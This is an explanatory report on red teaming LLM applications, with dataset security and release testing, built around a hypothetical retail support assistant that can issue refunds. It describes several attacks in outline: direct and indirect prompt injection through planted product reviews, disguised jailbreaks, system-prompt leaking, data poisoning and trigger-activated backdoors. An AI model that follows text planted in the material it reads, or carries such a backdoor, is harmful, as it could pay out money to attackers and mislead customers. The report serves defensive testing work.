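# Red teaming, dataset security and version tracking in the development of LLM applications

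## What parts make up an LLM application, and what is red teaming meant to find in it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM application is a product built around such a model, including the prompts, data, tools and filters that developers add. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, within agreed limits. Security teams tested company networks this way long before anyone did it to language models.

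Red teaming overlaps with two other jobs. Dataset security means keeping attackers away from the data a model learns from or reads while it runs. Version tracking means recording what went into each release, so that when an attack that used to fail starts to work, the team can find the change that made it possible.

### A support assistant that can issue refunds

Imagine a retailer with a customer-support assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions from company documents and can issue refunds. It has five parts:

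- A fine-tuned open-weight model. "Open-weight" means that the model's developer published its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that anyone can download and run it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, task-specific dataset, here a few thousand old support chats.
- A system prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions, which the application sends to the model with every request. One of them sets a limit on refunds.
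- A retrieval index, a searchable store of return policies, manuals and help articles.
- A refund tool, which is a function in the payment system that the model can call with an order number and an amount.
- An input filter that screens each customer message before it reaches the model.

When a customer writes, the filter checks the message and the application searches the index for relevant passages. The application then joins the system prompt, the passages and the message into one text. The model continues that text with either an answer or a call to the refund tool.

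The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) explains that the system prompt and the user's prompt reach the model joined together as strings. Most of the trouble starts with this joining. A conventional program keeps its code apart from the data it processes, so a customer can't change the refund rules by typing into the complaint box. In an LLM application, the rules and the complaint are both ordinary sentences in the same input. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) describes this blurring of code and data as a challenge unique to AI.

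### What an attacker can do to each part

The customer's message is the easiest way in. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions, and in direct prompt injection the attacker types it. For example, a customer could write a fake notice from management lifting the refund limit. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what it was trained or instructed to refuse. Prompt injection and jailbreaks overlap a lot. The Japan AI Safety Institute's example of direct injection, in which a user gets a system to write a phishing e-mail that its prompt forbids, is also a jailbreak.

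The institute sorts direct injections into two types. Some give an instruction that competes with the safeguards, such as telling the model to play a role or to begin its reply with certain words. Others disguise the request in a form the safeguards don't recognise, such as an encoding or synonyms. Disguised requests are the bigger problem for the input filter, because a filter that looks for forbidden words will miss them in Morse code. If the assistant also accepts photos of damaged goods, an attacker could put the forbidden words in a picture.

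An attacker can also use the retrieval index to reach the model without messaging the assistant. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Suppose the retailer indexes product reviews along with its own documents. An attacker posts a review containing hidden instructions, and weeks later a customer asks about the product. The search retrieves the review, and the model reads the attacker's text as part of its input. A filter that screens only customer messages would miss the review. To catch the attack, the retailer would have to screen the retrieved passages too, or check the model's output.

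Attackers may try to steal the system prompt. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls this prompt leaking, and notes that attackers can use a leaked prompt to write better injections. The institute wants such weaknesses fixed, even though a leak causes no financial loss by itself, because attackers use them to carry out further attacks.

Through the refund tool, bad output from the model can cause a bad payment. Booth and colleagues suggest checking that no model is in the critical path of a significant security decision without a human in the loop. For the retailer, this could mean having a clerk approve large refunds. It would also help to have the payment system enforce the refund limit, rather than relying on the model to follow its prompt. The tool can also have ordinary software flaws. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* gives the example of a tool server open to SQL injection, an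 attack that inserts database commands through an input field.

The remaining parts are the model and the data behind it. Data poisoning means planting or altering data so that a model trained on it, or reading it, behaves as the attacker wants. The retailer fine-tunes on support chats, so anyone who chats with support can add to its training data. Attackers can also poison the index. If someone plants a document there with a false return period, the assistant will repeat that period to customers. This isn't a prompt injection, because the document contains no instructions.

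Poisoning during training can leave a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A backdoored assistant might handle every normal request correctly but approve any refund when the message contains a certain odd product code. Red teaming is poorly suited to finding backdoors. The Japan AI Safety Institute says that testers can check for poisoning if they know the statistical biases of the training data or have specific poisoned examples or backdoors to look for, but that detecting it is otherwise very hard. This difficulty is a major reason to protect the dataset.

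An attacker with access to the retailer's storage could also replace or edit the model's weights directly, and a downloaded model file can already contain malicious code. Someone without that access could send the assistant huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers (model extraction). If the model was trained on customers' complaints, similar probing can violate their privacy by showing whether a given person's data was in the training set (membership inference) or by recovering some of that data (model inversion).

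Any of these weaknesses can also come back after a team has dealt with it. A security regression is a change after which an attack that used to fail succeeds, or an attack succeeds more often than before. For example, if an injection got a refund in 2 of 100 attempts before the retailer retrained its model on this month's chats, and in 15 of 100 afterwards (invented numbers), that is a regression. The definition includes how often an attack succeeds because LLMs are probabilistic and may answer the same input differently each time, so one failed attack proves little.

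### If another company hosts the model

The Japan AI Safety Institute lists five ways to supply the model in an LLM application. An organisation can:

- develop its own model;
- fine-tune a model that another organisation has pre-trained;
- build in an open-source model as it is;
- build in an open-source model and fine-tune it;
- use a model that another organisation runs, through an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends requests to another.

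The retailer's arrangement is closest to the fourth. The institute says that fine-tuning adds training data and so calls for customised red teaming.

If the retailer switches to a hosted model, the host holds the weights and is responsible for guarding them against theft and tampering. The retailer can't inspect the weights or keep an old copy for comparison. The host can also update the model on its own schedule, which could introduce a security regression even if the retailer changes nothing. The retailer also has to protect and test its connection to the host.

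But the retailer still writes the system prompt, fills the index, runs the filter and pays the refunds. Injection works through all of these, so the host's own testing isn't enough. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that a secure, well-tested external model doesn't guarantee a secure system, and it wants red teams to test the whole system. Booth and colleagues add that the parties can agree in writing who is responsible for each security practice.

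### How red teaming differs from other tests

Suppose the refund tool never checks whether an order belongs to the customer asking for the refund. A code review, in which a person reads the source code, could catch the missing check. A penetration tester, who looks for exploitable flaws in servers, interfaces and logins, might bypass the assistant and reach the tool directly. A benchmark, which uses the same fixed test inputs and scoring for every model, would probably miss the flaw because nobody wrote it with this retailer's orders in mind. A red teamer would try to talk the assistant into refunding a stranger's order, changing approach after each refusal.

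The limits of code review matter more in an LLM application than in ordinary software, because the model's behaviour is encoded in billions of numbers that nobody can read the way they read source code. Someone has to run the assistant to find out whether it will give in to a persuasive customer. Booth and colleagues put the review of readable code and the testing of running code under separate practices, and they list red teaming and penetration testing as two forms of the latter. These two overlap in practice, and OWASP AI Exchange recommends combining AI red teaming with conventional application security testing.

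Red teaming for LLM applications also covers more than break-ins. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, divides the work into four areas: the model, the implementation, the infrastructure and behaviour at runtime. For the assistant, these would roughly be the fine-tuned model alone; the system prompt and filter; the index, the refund tool and the servers; and what happens when real people use it. The risks OWASP lists include toxic or biased output and confident falsehoods, as well as prompt injection and data leakage. The Japan AI Safety Institute also lists fairness, privacy and transparency alongside security.

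Under these definitions, it counts as a finding when an assistant insults a customer or invents a warranty, even if no one stole anything. Testing this broadly requires different skills. People who are good at finding bias are often not good at finding backdoors, and OWASP notes that separate expert teams may handle them. The broad definitions also make it easier for a manager and a tester to mean different things when they say an application was red-teamed.

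A red teaming exercise in which every attack fails doesn't show that the application is safe. Testers work within a budget and a deadline, and the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that a real attacker may still succeed where they failed.

### Six stages in the life of the system

Different attacks become possible at different stages of development. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It uses six stages from a risk framework by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and assigns three kinds of data risk to them. The first is the data supply chain, the route by which data reaches the team, often through third parties. The second is maliciously modified data, the agencies' term for poisoned data. The third is data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually diverges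 from the data its developers trained it on.

| Stage | What it means for the support assistant | Data risks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Deciding whether the model may issue refunds at all, and who might abuse that | Supply chain |
| Collect and process data | Gathering old chats for fine-tuning and documents for the index | Supply chain, poisoned data |
| Build and use the model | Fine-tuning the downloaded model | Supply chain, poisoned data |
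| Verify and validate | Testing the model, including by attack | Supply chain, poisoned data |
| Deploy and use | Connecting the assistant to customers and the payment system | Supply chain, poisoned data, drift |
| Operate and monitor | Watching logs, reassessing risks, responding to incidents | Supply chain, poisoned data, drift |

Development can return to earlier stages in the table. NSA, CISA and FBI say that verification must be repeated each time new data or user feedback enters the model, and that such data needs the same protection as the original training data. If the retailer retrains every month on chats that customers rated highly, it returns to the collecting stage every month. Testing once before launch is clearly not enough, though which changes call for a new round of red teaming is a question of timing.

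### What NIST SP 800-218A adds, and what it leaves out

Software teams already use NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) as a reference for this sort of work. It sets out practices for preparing an organisation, protecting its software, producing it securely and responding to vulnerabilities. In July 2024, NIST published an extension for AI models by Booth and colleagues, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Special Publication 800-218A). NIST's announcement lists three audiences for it, which are model producers, builders of systems that use those models, and buyers of those systems. The retailer belongs to the second group and, because it fine-tunes, partly to the first.

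Booth and colleagues keep most of the older practices and attach AI-specific advice to them, such as scanning an acquired model for malicious content before using it. They also add a few things that the SSDF (version 1.1) lacked:

- A new practice of confirming the integrity of training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data before use. Teams look for signs of poisoning and tampering, track where the data came from, record which data has no known origin, and include adversarial samples in training and testing.
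- A task of protecting that data from unauthorised access and modification.
- A task of protecting model weights and configuration parameters in the same way.
- A task of continuously monitoring how software behaves in development environments, to pick up suspicious activity.

These additions treat data and weights as assets to secure in their own right. They suit the retailer's fine-tuned model well but its retrieval index less well, because the four kinds of data in the new practice are all used to make or test a model, while the index holds documents that the model reads afterwards. A retailer that followed the list exactly could check every training chat and still leave the index open to text from anyone who writes a review.

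Booth and colleagues also exclude the deployment and operation of AI systems and most of data governance. They cover only cybersecurity, not bias, privacy or intellectual property, so their scope is much narrower than OWASP's. They describe what to do but mostly leave out how to do it, and they call the result a starting point rather than a checklist.

NIST doesn't appear to have revised SP 800-218A. In March 2026 it still listed the July 2024 text as final, and in October it was still naming the publication as a basis for newer work. The parent framework is changing, however. NIST published a draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) in December 2025. According to NIST, the draft adds one practice on continuous improvement and another on making software updates robust and reliable, which bears directly on regressions. NIST planned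 to finish it by the end of March 2026, but in April the draft was still the latest news on NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page.

Of several supplements under way, the closest to the retailer's needs is NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project to adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) One planned overlay covers LLM assistants. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes another, for developers, that would map the catalogue's controls to the practices in SP 800-218A. In October 2026 the only overlay draft available was an outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify), so the retailer can't use any of this yet.

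SP 800-218A relies on a separate NIST taxonomy for the names and mechanisms of attacks. A new draft of that taxonomy by Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, came out on 9 November 2026, and NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions as well as producing text. The assistant is one of these because it has the refund tool. The gap around operation may also narrow, because MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to update NIST's incident-response guidance to cover attacks on AI systems, and possibly malfunctions and misuse.

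## When in development should red teaming take place, and which changes call for more?

The Japan AI Safety Institute expects red teaming both before and after release. This advice comes from version 1.10 of its guide, published in March 2025, which the institute still listed as the latest in August 2026.

### Before release

The first exercise should happen before customers can use the system, but the Japan AI Safety Institute wants the red team involved much earlier, while the system is still being planned. The red team has nothing to attack yet, but it can analyse the risks from the attacker's side by asking what someone would want from the system and which parts they would go through to get it.

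Before anyone writes code, the retailer could ask its payments staff how a dishonest customer would get paid twice. If they decide that the model can't be relied on to enforce the refund limit, the developers can build the limit into the payment system from the start, rather than having to rebuild the refund tool when they find the problem a week before launch. Avoiding such rework is the institute's main reason for starting in the planning phase.

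For a large or complicated system, the institute allows the red team to split the first exercise by component or layer and fit the pieces around the tests that developers run anyway. A unit test checks one component alone, an integration test checks whether components work together, and a system test checks the finished product. For the assistant, a natural division would be:

- During unit testing, attack the fine-tuned model without its filter, and send disguised requests to the filter without the model.
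- During integration testing, plant a document in a test copy of the index and see whether the model follows the instructions in it.
- During system testing, try to obtain a refund from start to finish, in a copy of the shop that pays out no real money.

The system test matters most here, because some attacks succeed only if several parts fail together. A poisoned review might get past the filter and lead the model to trigger a payment, even though the filter, the model and the refund tool each passed their own tests. The institute also recommends that experts in the business check the system before release. For the retailer, these would be the people who already deal with refund fraud.

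OWASP divides testing into four areas (model, implementation, system and runtime) and describes three lifecycle stages (acquiring a model, experimenting and training, and serving the model to users). It doesn't assign each area to one stage, and it warns that the work won't follow a neat sequence. The timing in this table is therefore an inference from what has to exist before each area can be tested.

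| Area | When testing can start | Work on the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | When the retailer downloads the model, and again after fine-tuning | Check where the model came from, scan the file for malware, try jailbreaks on the model alone |
| Implementation | When the prompt, filter and index exist | Try to get round the prompt and the filter, plant documents in the index |
| System | When all the parts run together in a test environment | Attack the servers and third-party software, try to make the model misuse the refund tool |
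| Runtime | In trials with real staff, and then after launch | See whether clerks approve any refund that the assistant recommends |

The runtime row is easy to overlook. If the retailer relies on a clerk to approve large refunds, the clerk is part of the defence. After seeing two hundred correct recommendations, the clerk may not read the next one carefully. OWASP includes this kind of over-reliance among the things to test.

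Early results can save work later. OWASP suggests retrying attacks that worked on the bare model against the full system. A jailbreak that works on the model alone may fail once a content filter is in front of it, which makes it less urgent. Some tests don't need the model. To test the filter itself, it may be quicker to hand-write messages it should block than to get a model to produce them.

### Changes that call for another round

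After release, the Japan AI Safety Institute names four kinds of change that should prompt more red teaming:

- drift in the system's surroundings;
- new or changed safeguards;
- model parameters updated through further training;
- changed system prompts.

It also calls for red teaming when new threats appear or something unexpected happens, for instance in a system that keeps learning from its users' messages.

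Unlike the other changes, drift can happen without the retailer changing anything. In data drift, customers might start writing in a language that was rare in the old support chats. In concept drift, the messages stay the same but the right response to them changes. For example, a new consumer law might require the retailer to pay a refund that the assistant used to refuse correctly. A team that tests only when it releases a new version would miss both, so it also needs to test on a schedule.

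New safeguards also call for more red teaming, because a new filter may not work, or may replace an old rule that was stopping some other attack without anyone realising. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, gives an example from NewsGuard's 2023 tests of whether chatbots would produce false news stories. OpenAI and Google had reportedly strengthened the safeguards on ChatGPT-4 and Bard, but five months later the chatbots were still producing false narratives to the same degree.

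Ofcom's own recommendation is broader than the institute's list. Ofcom says that a new assessment should ideally follow every major development, including before and after developers add safety measures, but it doesn't specify what counts as major.

These triggers determine when the retailer should test, but the institute sets no minimum test for each one. The whole middle column of the next table is therefore inferred from how an attacker could use each part. The right-hand column gives any support from published guidance. In the table, a regression suite is a maintained set of tests that the team reruns whenever the application changes.

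| Change | Minimum test | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | Rerun the regression suite on the whole assistant, then spend an hour or two attacking the rule that changed | The Japan AI Safety Institute names this trigger |
| Changed filter or other safeguard | Send the filter hand-written test messages, then rerun the suite | The Japan AI Safety Institute names this trigger, and OWASP suggests hand-written tests for filters |
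| New tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses | Review its code and permissions, then attack it alone and in combination with the refund tool | OWASP lists tests of tool access and of attacks that chain several tools; the trigger is inference |
| New base model | Repeat the model tests before and after fine-tuning, then run a full exercise | Ofcom advises a new assessment after major developments; counting this as one is inference |
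| New training data | Check the data before training, rerun the suite afterwards and compare the results with the previous version's | The Japan AI Safety Institute names retrained parameters as a trigger; NSA, CISA and FBI want verification repeated when new data enters the model |
| New indexed documents | Scan them for hidden instructions and ask questions that make the search retrieve them; attack any new kind of source by hand | OWASP lists tests for a poisoned index; the trigger is inference |

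The table calls for a real test after a prompt edit because even a small edit can do a lot of damage. Suppose a manager adds a line telling the assistant to be generous with loyal customers. The edit takes a minute and involves no programming, but it gives attackers a new claim to try, since anyone can say they have shopped there for ten years. The regression suite may not contain that claim, so somebody should spend an hour or two testing the new rule.

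The retailer might add documents every day, which is too often to run a red-teaming exercise for each one, so the routine check has to be automatic. Who can write to a source probably matters more than how many documents it contains. A hundred manuals from the retailer's own staff are less worrying than one feed of customer reviews, and connecting that feed for the first time warrants an exercise that tries to attack the assistant through it.

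A new base model calls for the most red teaming, because the retailer can't assume any earlier result still holds. The old model may have refused an attack for reasons nobody knows, and those reasons may not apply to the new one.

Small changes also add up. An assistant could pass the suite after each of twenty prompt edits without any person having seriously attacked it since launch. The institute suggests two ways to red team a system already in use. The team can test each subsystem in turn and then the whole, much like a security audit, or it can concentrate on particular scenarios, threats or attack methods. The narrower approach suits most of the changes in the table, but the audit is a better fit for an assistant that has accumulated many small edits.

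### How a release gate works

A release gate is a check that a version must pass before the team deploys it. The retailer's developers could first freeze a candidate version, meaning that they stop changing it. They would then run the tests that the change calls for and compare the results with limits set in advance and with the current version's results. If the candidate passes, they would release it; otherwise they would fix it, freeze it again and repeat the tests. Freezing is important because editing the prompt after the tests would produce a version that nobody has tested.

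A gate depends on two of Ofcom's recommendations: evaluators should set the threshold for "unsafe" beforehand, and firms should keep open the option of stopping a roll-out if the weaknesses are excessive. Without a threshold, people start arguing about what is acceptable after they have seen the results, when they know which answer would delay the launch. Experts told Ofcom that firms find it hard to add safeguards after an exercise, and that some skip this step because they are eager to deploy.

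#### Who decides, and who may waive a failure

A routine change, such as a prompt edit, can be released automatically if it passes the test suite and the short manual attack. A person needs to decide whether to release a change that fails either check or introduces a new tool or base model.

The Japan AI Safety Institute asks business executives to approve the exercise at the start, and asks the red team to report any critical weakness immediately instead of saving it for the final report. In the institute's process, the manager responsible for the system then draws up an improvement plan for management to approve. The institute also wants the person who plans the attacks to be independent of that manager. The same reasoning applies to the release decision. The product manager has a launch date to meet, so it would be better to give the decision to an executive who answers for refund losses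 and has read the red team's findings.

Sooner or later, someone will want to release a version that failed. A total ban on waivers probably wouldn't last through the first busy Christmas season, and people would start to work around the gate. A workable rule, suggested here rather than taken from the published guidance, is that only the executive can grant a waiver, in writing, with an expiry date and a temporary limit on the harm. For the assistant, that limit might be a cap of €20 on any refund without a clerk's approval.

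A common but suspect excuse for a waiver is that the weakness appears only after a long conversation. An expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on such a weakness, for example one that takes more than 20 exchanges to appear, because ordinary users don't behave like that. This reasoning makes some sense for a chatbot that might say something offensive, but much less for an assistant that pays out money, because a thief will willingly send 30 messages to get a €200 refund.

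#### How much time to leave for fixes

The institute advises leaving enough time in the schedule for countermeasures and modifications, but doesn't say how much. It describes fixes in stages, which helps when time is short. An emergency measure might be to switch off the refund tool. A provisional measure might be to send every refund to a clerk. A fundamental measure would be to have the payment system enforce the refund limit. The retailer could launch with the provisional measure and do the fundamental work afterwards, as long as somebody checks that it gets done.

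The retest needs its own place in the schedule. OWASP lists it as a separate activity, with its own report and a decision about any remaining risk. The institute instead has the organisation dissolve the red team once management approves the improvement plan, and recommends another round after the fixes only if necessary. The retailer could then have a finished fix but no red team to test it. The institute partly makes up for this by requiring a detailed record of each attack, which lets someone else replay the attack once the fix is in place.

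When retesting a fix, the tester should try variations of the old attack as well as replaying it, because the developer may have blocked one wording and left the weakness in place. Each fix also changes a safeguard or a prompt, so it calls for more testing. Several rounds of testing and fixing are therefore normal. If the retailer plans for only one round and the first retest fails, it has to choose between a late launch and a waiver.

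### What exercises cost, and how often to run them

According to Ofcom, no firm publishes the full cost of its red teaming, so it estimated the cost of a first exercise at a fictional social media service. The service wants to add a chatbot and is worried about content on eating disorders. The team has 12 people: a specialist in AI, a specialist in the harm and 10 technologists. They write prompts by hand, use a language model to produce variations until they have 10,000, and score the results with the help of automated classifiers.

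| Phase | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 10 |
| Setting objectives and scope | 12 |
| Developing scenarios | 21 |
| Running the attacks | 55 |
| Analysing results | 30 |
| Drafting the report | 15 |
| **Total** | **143** |

That is roughly two-thirds of one person's working year. The total excludes the cost of fixing what the team finds and the cost of computing, which Ofcom expects to be minor for most services. More than 60% of the time goes on preparation, analysis and writing, so a tool that only sends attacks faster would reduce the total by less than 40%.

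The length of a red teaming exercise matters as much as the labour. If the phases run one after another, Ofcom's figures add up to 38 working days, or nearly eight weeks. The retailer retrains its model every month, so the next version would already be in use by the time the report on the previous one arrived. Twelve such exercises a year for one support assistant would also take about 1,700 person-days, the work of seven or eight full-time staff.

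These numbers are only a rough guide for the retailer. Ofcom's example covers one type of harm and no tools that spend money, and Ofcom expects later exercises to cost less as a team gains experience. It also says that a small organisation can run a useful exercise with one person and a few types of harm. For a larger exercise, Ofcom reports that OpenAI invited 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, apparently at about $100 an hour. Their fees would total $50,000 to $200,000, excluding the cost of OpenAI's own staff.

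Automated tests are an alternative, since a regression suite can run every night. OWASP considers speed and consistency their main strengths. Running the same prompts against each version can show whether the assistant's behaviour has changed. OWASP describes an unnamed large organisation that has had a formal AI red teaming process since 2018 and now uses an automated framework to test thousands of prompts quickly, while people look for gaps.

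OWASP is more cautious about interpreting the results. Tools vary widely in how accurately they detect successful attacks, so a person still has to review the output. A model that passes most of a tool's tests may fail others that the tool doesn't include. These gaps are the main weakness of relying on automation alone. A fixed suite works well for detecting when an old attack succeeds again, but it only covers attacks that someone has added to it. Tools that generate new prompts help somewhat, though they are unlikely to generate one that exploits the retailer's loyalty scheme if they have no information about it.

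Human red teamers are too expensive to use on every release, and one of Ofcom's interviewees said that they often reach a saturation point after about 20 hours of reviewing content.

The two methods therefore work best together, with people finding new attacks and machines repeating them. OWASP's newer guidance appears to take this approach. *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists an eight-phase GenAI Red Teaming Manual. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, says the manual's method feeds successful attacks back into the automated process that builds and tests each new version. The manual was still open for public comment in July 2026, and NeuralTrust sells products in this market, so its support is not evidence that the method works.

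A bug bounty can bring in outside testers between scheduled exercises. Ofcom describes how Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid outside hackers for each weakness they found in its image and chatbot features. A member of Snap's safety team was surprised that many of them knew little about AI and got past the filters through creativity and persistence. The retailer would have to confine such hackers to a test copy of the shop so that they couldn't obtain real refunds.

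There is little evidence on how often firms test. In Ofcom's interviews, many model developers described one comprehensive round before release, while others tested repeatedly during development and deployment. Those interviews are from 2024 or earlier and mostly concern companies that build models, so they are weak evidence about retailers in 2026. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends testing periodically or as needed, without naming an interval.

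A reasonable plan for the support assistant would be to run the regression suite nightly and on every release, a targeted exercise for each new tool or document source, and a full exercise before launch, with each new base model, and at least once a year. The yearly interval is a judgement: a retailer with a €20 refund limit could justify a longer one, while a bank whose assistant moves customers' savings would want a shorter one.

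### Testing duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places testing duties on two groups, and the retailer probably belongs to neither. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable models, must evaluate those models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests. This duty has applied since August 2025, and fine-tuning a model on a few thousand support chats is unlikely to shift it to the retailer.

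The other group is providers of high-risk systems, meaning organisations that develop such a system, or have one developed, and market it or put it into service under their own name. Before the system goes on the market or into use, they must test it against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone is creditworthy, and AI safety components in products that already need outside safety checks. The list does not include answering questions about returns or paying refunds.

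Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act also requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and so does one that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. If the retailer let its assistant decide which customers may buy on credit, the retailer could become the provider of a high-risk system, even though its developers might think they were only adding another tool.

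## How is the scope of a red-team exercise set?

The scope of a red-team exercise is a written agreement on what the testers may attack, from where, with what information and for how long. A team sets the scope separately for each exercise, because a prompt edit and a new base model need exercises of very different sizes. Suppose the retailer is planning the exercise it will run before connecting its feed of customer reviews to the assistant's retrieval index.

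The Japan AI Safety Institute has the red team begin by collecting diagrams of the system and its network, then tracing where the model's inputs come from and where its outputs go. The team does this to find out whether someone who controls the model's output could use it to attack the rest of the system. On the retailer's diagram, a line would run from the review form through the index and the model to the refund tool. The team also lists the existing defences and every plug-in and library, with its version and permissions. If a plug-in has more permissions than it needs, an attacker can do more with it.

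### Assets, attacker and access points

The assets are whatever the retailer would lose if an attack succeeded, mainly the refund money and the customers' order records. The institute also names seven concerns that the team must consider: toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. The team can set a lower standard where a concern hardly applies. For example, a system that handles no personal information doesn't need the high standard of privacy that the refund assistant needs.

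Knowing the assets helps the team decide what to ignore. OWASP AI Exchange suggests leaving out attacks whose success the organisation would accept, but keeping a record of them in case it becomes less tolerant. The retailer loses almost nothing if a customer gets the assistant to write a poem, but if the customer gets it to promise a price, the retailer may have to ask a lawyer whether the promise is binding.

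The assumed attacker could be an outsider, an employee, a contractor, an administrator or someone who has already broken through the firewall. For the review feed, the obvious choice is a dishonest customer with an ordinary account and no inside knowledge. A support worker who can edit help articles would need different tests, because the retailer trusts its own articles more than reviews.

Access points are the places where the attack enters. The institute distinguishes attacks over the internet, from an office or development site, and from inside a data centre. Each can include several access points. Over the internet, for example, the dishonest customer could use the review form, the chat box or a photo of damaged goods. Where an access point is hard to test or the risk is low, the team may use a simulation or an assessment on paper instead.

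OWASP AI Exchange recommends that testers plant documents through the same access a real attacker would have and let them go through the real indexing process. A tester who pastes a hostile review straight into the model's input skips the retailer's moderators and the search, either of which might have stopped it. Testers should also plant text in documents that don't rank first in the search, since the system may retrieve those too.

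### What the testers know, and what a hosted model rules out

In black-box testing, testers start with no knowledge of how the system works inside. In white-box testing, they have its design and specifications, and in gray-box testing they have some of this information. The institute lets the team choose one of these approaches for each component.

Black-box testing is closest to an outsider's position, but an outsider may have months to learn how the assistant behaves, while the retailer's testers might have eight days. Giving them the system prompt and the search settings makes up for some of that difference, because they can aim at the exact wording of the refund rule. But they may then find an attack that no customer could have worked out, so they should note what inside information each attack depended on.

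If another company hosts the model, the retailer has fewer options. This table applies the institute's advice to both arrangements.

| Choice | The retailer runs an open-weight model | Another company hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Black-box or white-box, with access to weights and confidence values | Black-box only, as a rule |
| Logs | Whatever the retailer decides to record | Only what the host supplies under its terms of service |
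| Number of queries | The retailer's hardware sets the limit | The licence may set a limit |
| Attacks that exhaust computing power | Possible on hardware that nobody else uses | Off limits, because they could affect the host's other customers |
| Leaks from training data | Testers can compare answers with the fine-tuning data | Hard to check, because the training data is usually unknown |
| Known attacks | An older, modified model may lack newer defences | The host has often dealt with them, so testers check its defences and focus on the newest attacks |

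Query limits can make an exercise much longer. If the host allowed 1,000 requests a day (an invented figure), 5,000 single-message attacks would take at least five days. A conversation in which the customer sends 20 messages would use 20 requests.

The ban on exhausting computing power also covers a single request that takes a lot of it to process, so sending fewer messages doesn't get round the ban. The retailer needs to read the host's terms before anyone sends an attack. Testing from a separate account would also be sensible, in case the host suspends it for suspicious activity.

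The missing logs matter less if the retailer records every request and response on its own side. That record won't show what happened inside the host's system, such as whether a refusal came from the model or from a hidden filter. The institute advises asking the provider for logs during preparation and deciding which service will supply each log. The retailer can still do white-box testing on its own prompt, filter, index and refund tool.

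### The test environment and the level of proof

A team can attack the live system, a staging environment (a close copy for testing) or the environment where developers build the software. Live testing is the most realistic, but it can slow the service and set off alarms. The institute also warns that attacking a system that learns from its users may cause damage that is hard to undo.

The retailer has this problem because it fine-tunes on support chats. If testers attacked the live assistant, their messages could end up in next month's training data. A hostile review in the live index could also affect a real customer's conversation before anyone removed it. Staging is the better choice for this exercise, even though results there may differ from those in the live system.

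OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. It also recommends sending attacks through the application's normal interface so that they pass through its filters. Before attacking, the team should confirm that each control works on ordinary requests. Otherwise, if an oversized refund goes through during the attack, the team may not know whether the attacker got past the refund limit or the limit was never switched on.

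The last choice is how much proof to ask for. The institute describes three levels, which could apply to the refund tool as follows:

- Show that an attack is possible. A tester finds that the tool uses a version of a library with a known flaw.
- Provide evidence that it would probably work. With the payment system disconnected, the model produces a call to refund somebody else's order.
- Confirm that it works. A simulated payment system records the refund.

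Confirming that an attack succeeds takes more work and can do more damage than reporting a suspected weakness, but it shows whether a later check would have stopped the attack. Simulated payments make confirmation practical to require for refunds. For an outdated library, the version number is usually enough reason to update it.

### Turning risks into attack scenarios

The scope so far allows thousands of possible attacks. Steps 6 and 7 of the Japan AI Safety Institute's process narrow them down.

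In step 6, the team writes risk scenarios, which describe what could go wrong, where, and what damage it would do. The person planning the attacks first points out the weak areas. Data scientists and IT staff next judge whether an attack is feasible and how far its effects would spread. The system's managers and the risk department then estimate the harm to the business. The team keeps the scenarios that are likely to succeed or would be very damaging.

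For the review feed, the planner might say that the model could follow text in a review as if it were an instruction. The IT staff would add that the model can call the refund tool in the same conversation. The payments manager would then estimate how much money could be lost before anyone noticed. It also helps to imagine particular users, including honest ones whom a planted review could mislead.

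The institute recommends OWASP's ranking of risks for LLM applications as a source of scenarios. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the new edition ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means giving an AI system too much power to act on its own. Practitioners' votes accounted for 75% of the ranking, and data from 6,639 recorded incidents for the rest.

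Few of those incidents involved prompt injection. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to block it, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the databases would look the same if companies didn't report injections, or if injections were rarer than practitioners think. The ranking is therefore more useful for suggesting ideas than for estimating how likely an attack is. Its project leads also say that once a model can call tools, the risk belongs in a separate list for agents, the OWASP Agentic Top 10, so the retailer needs both lists.

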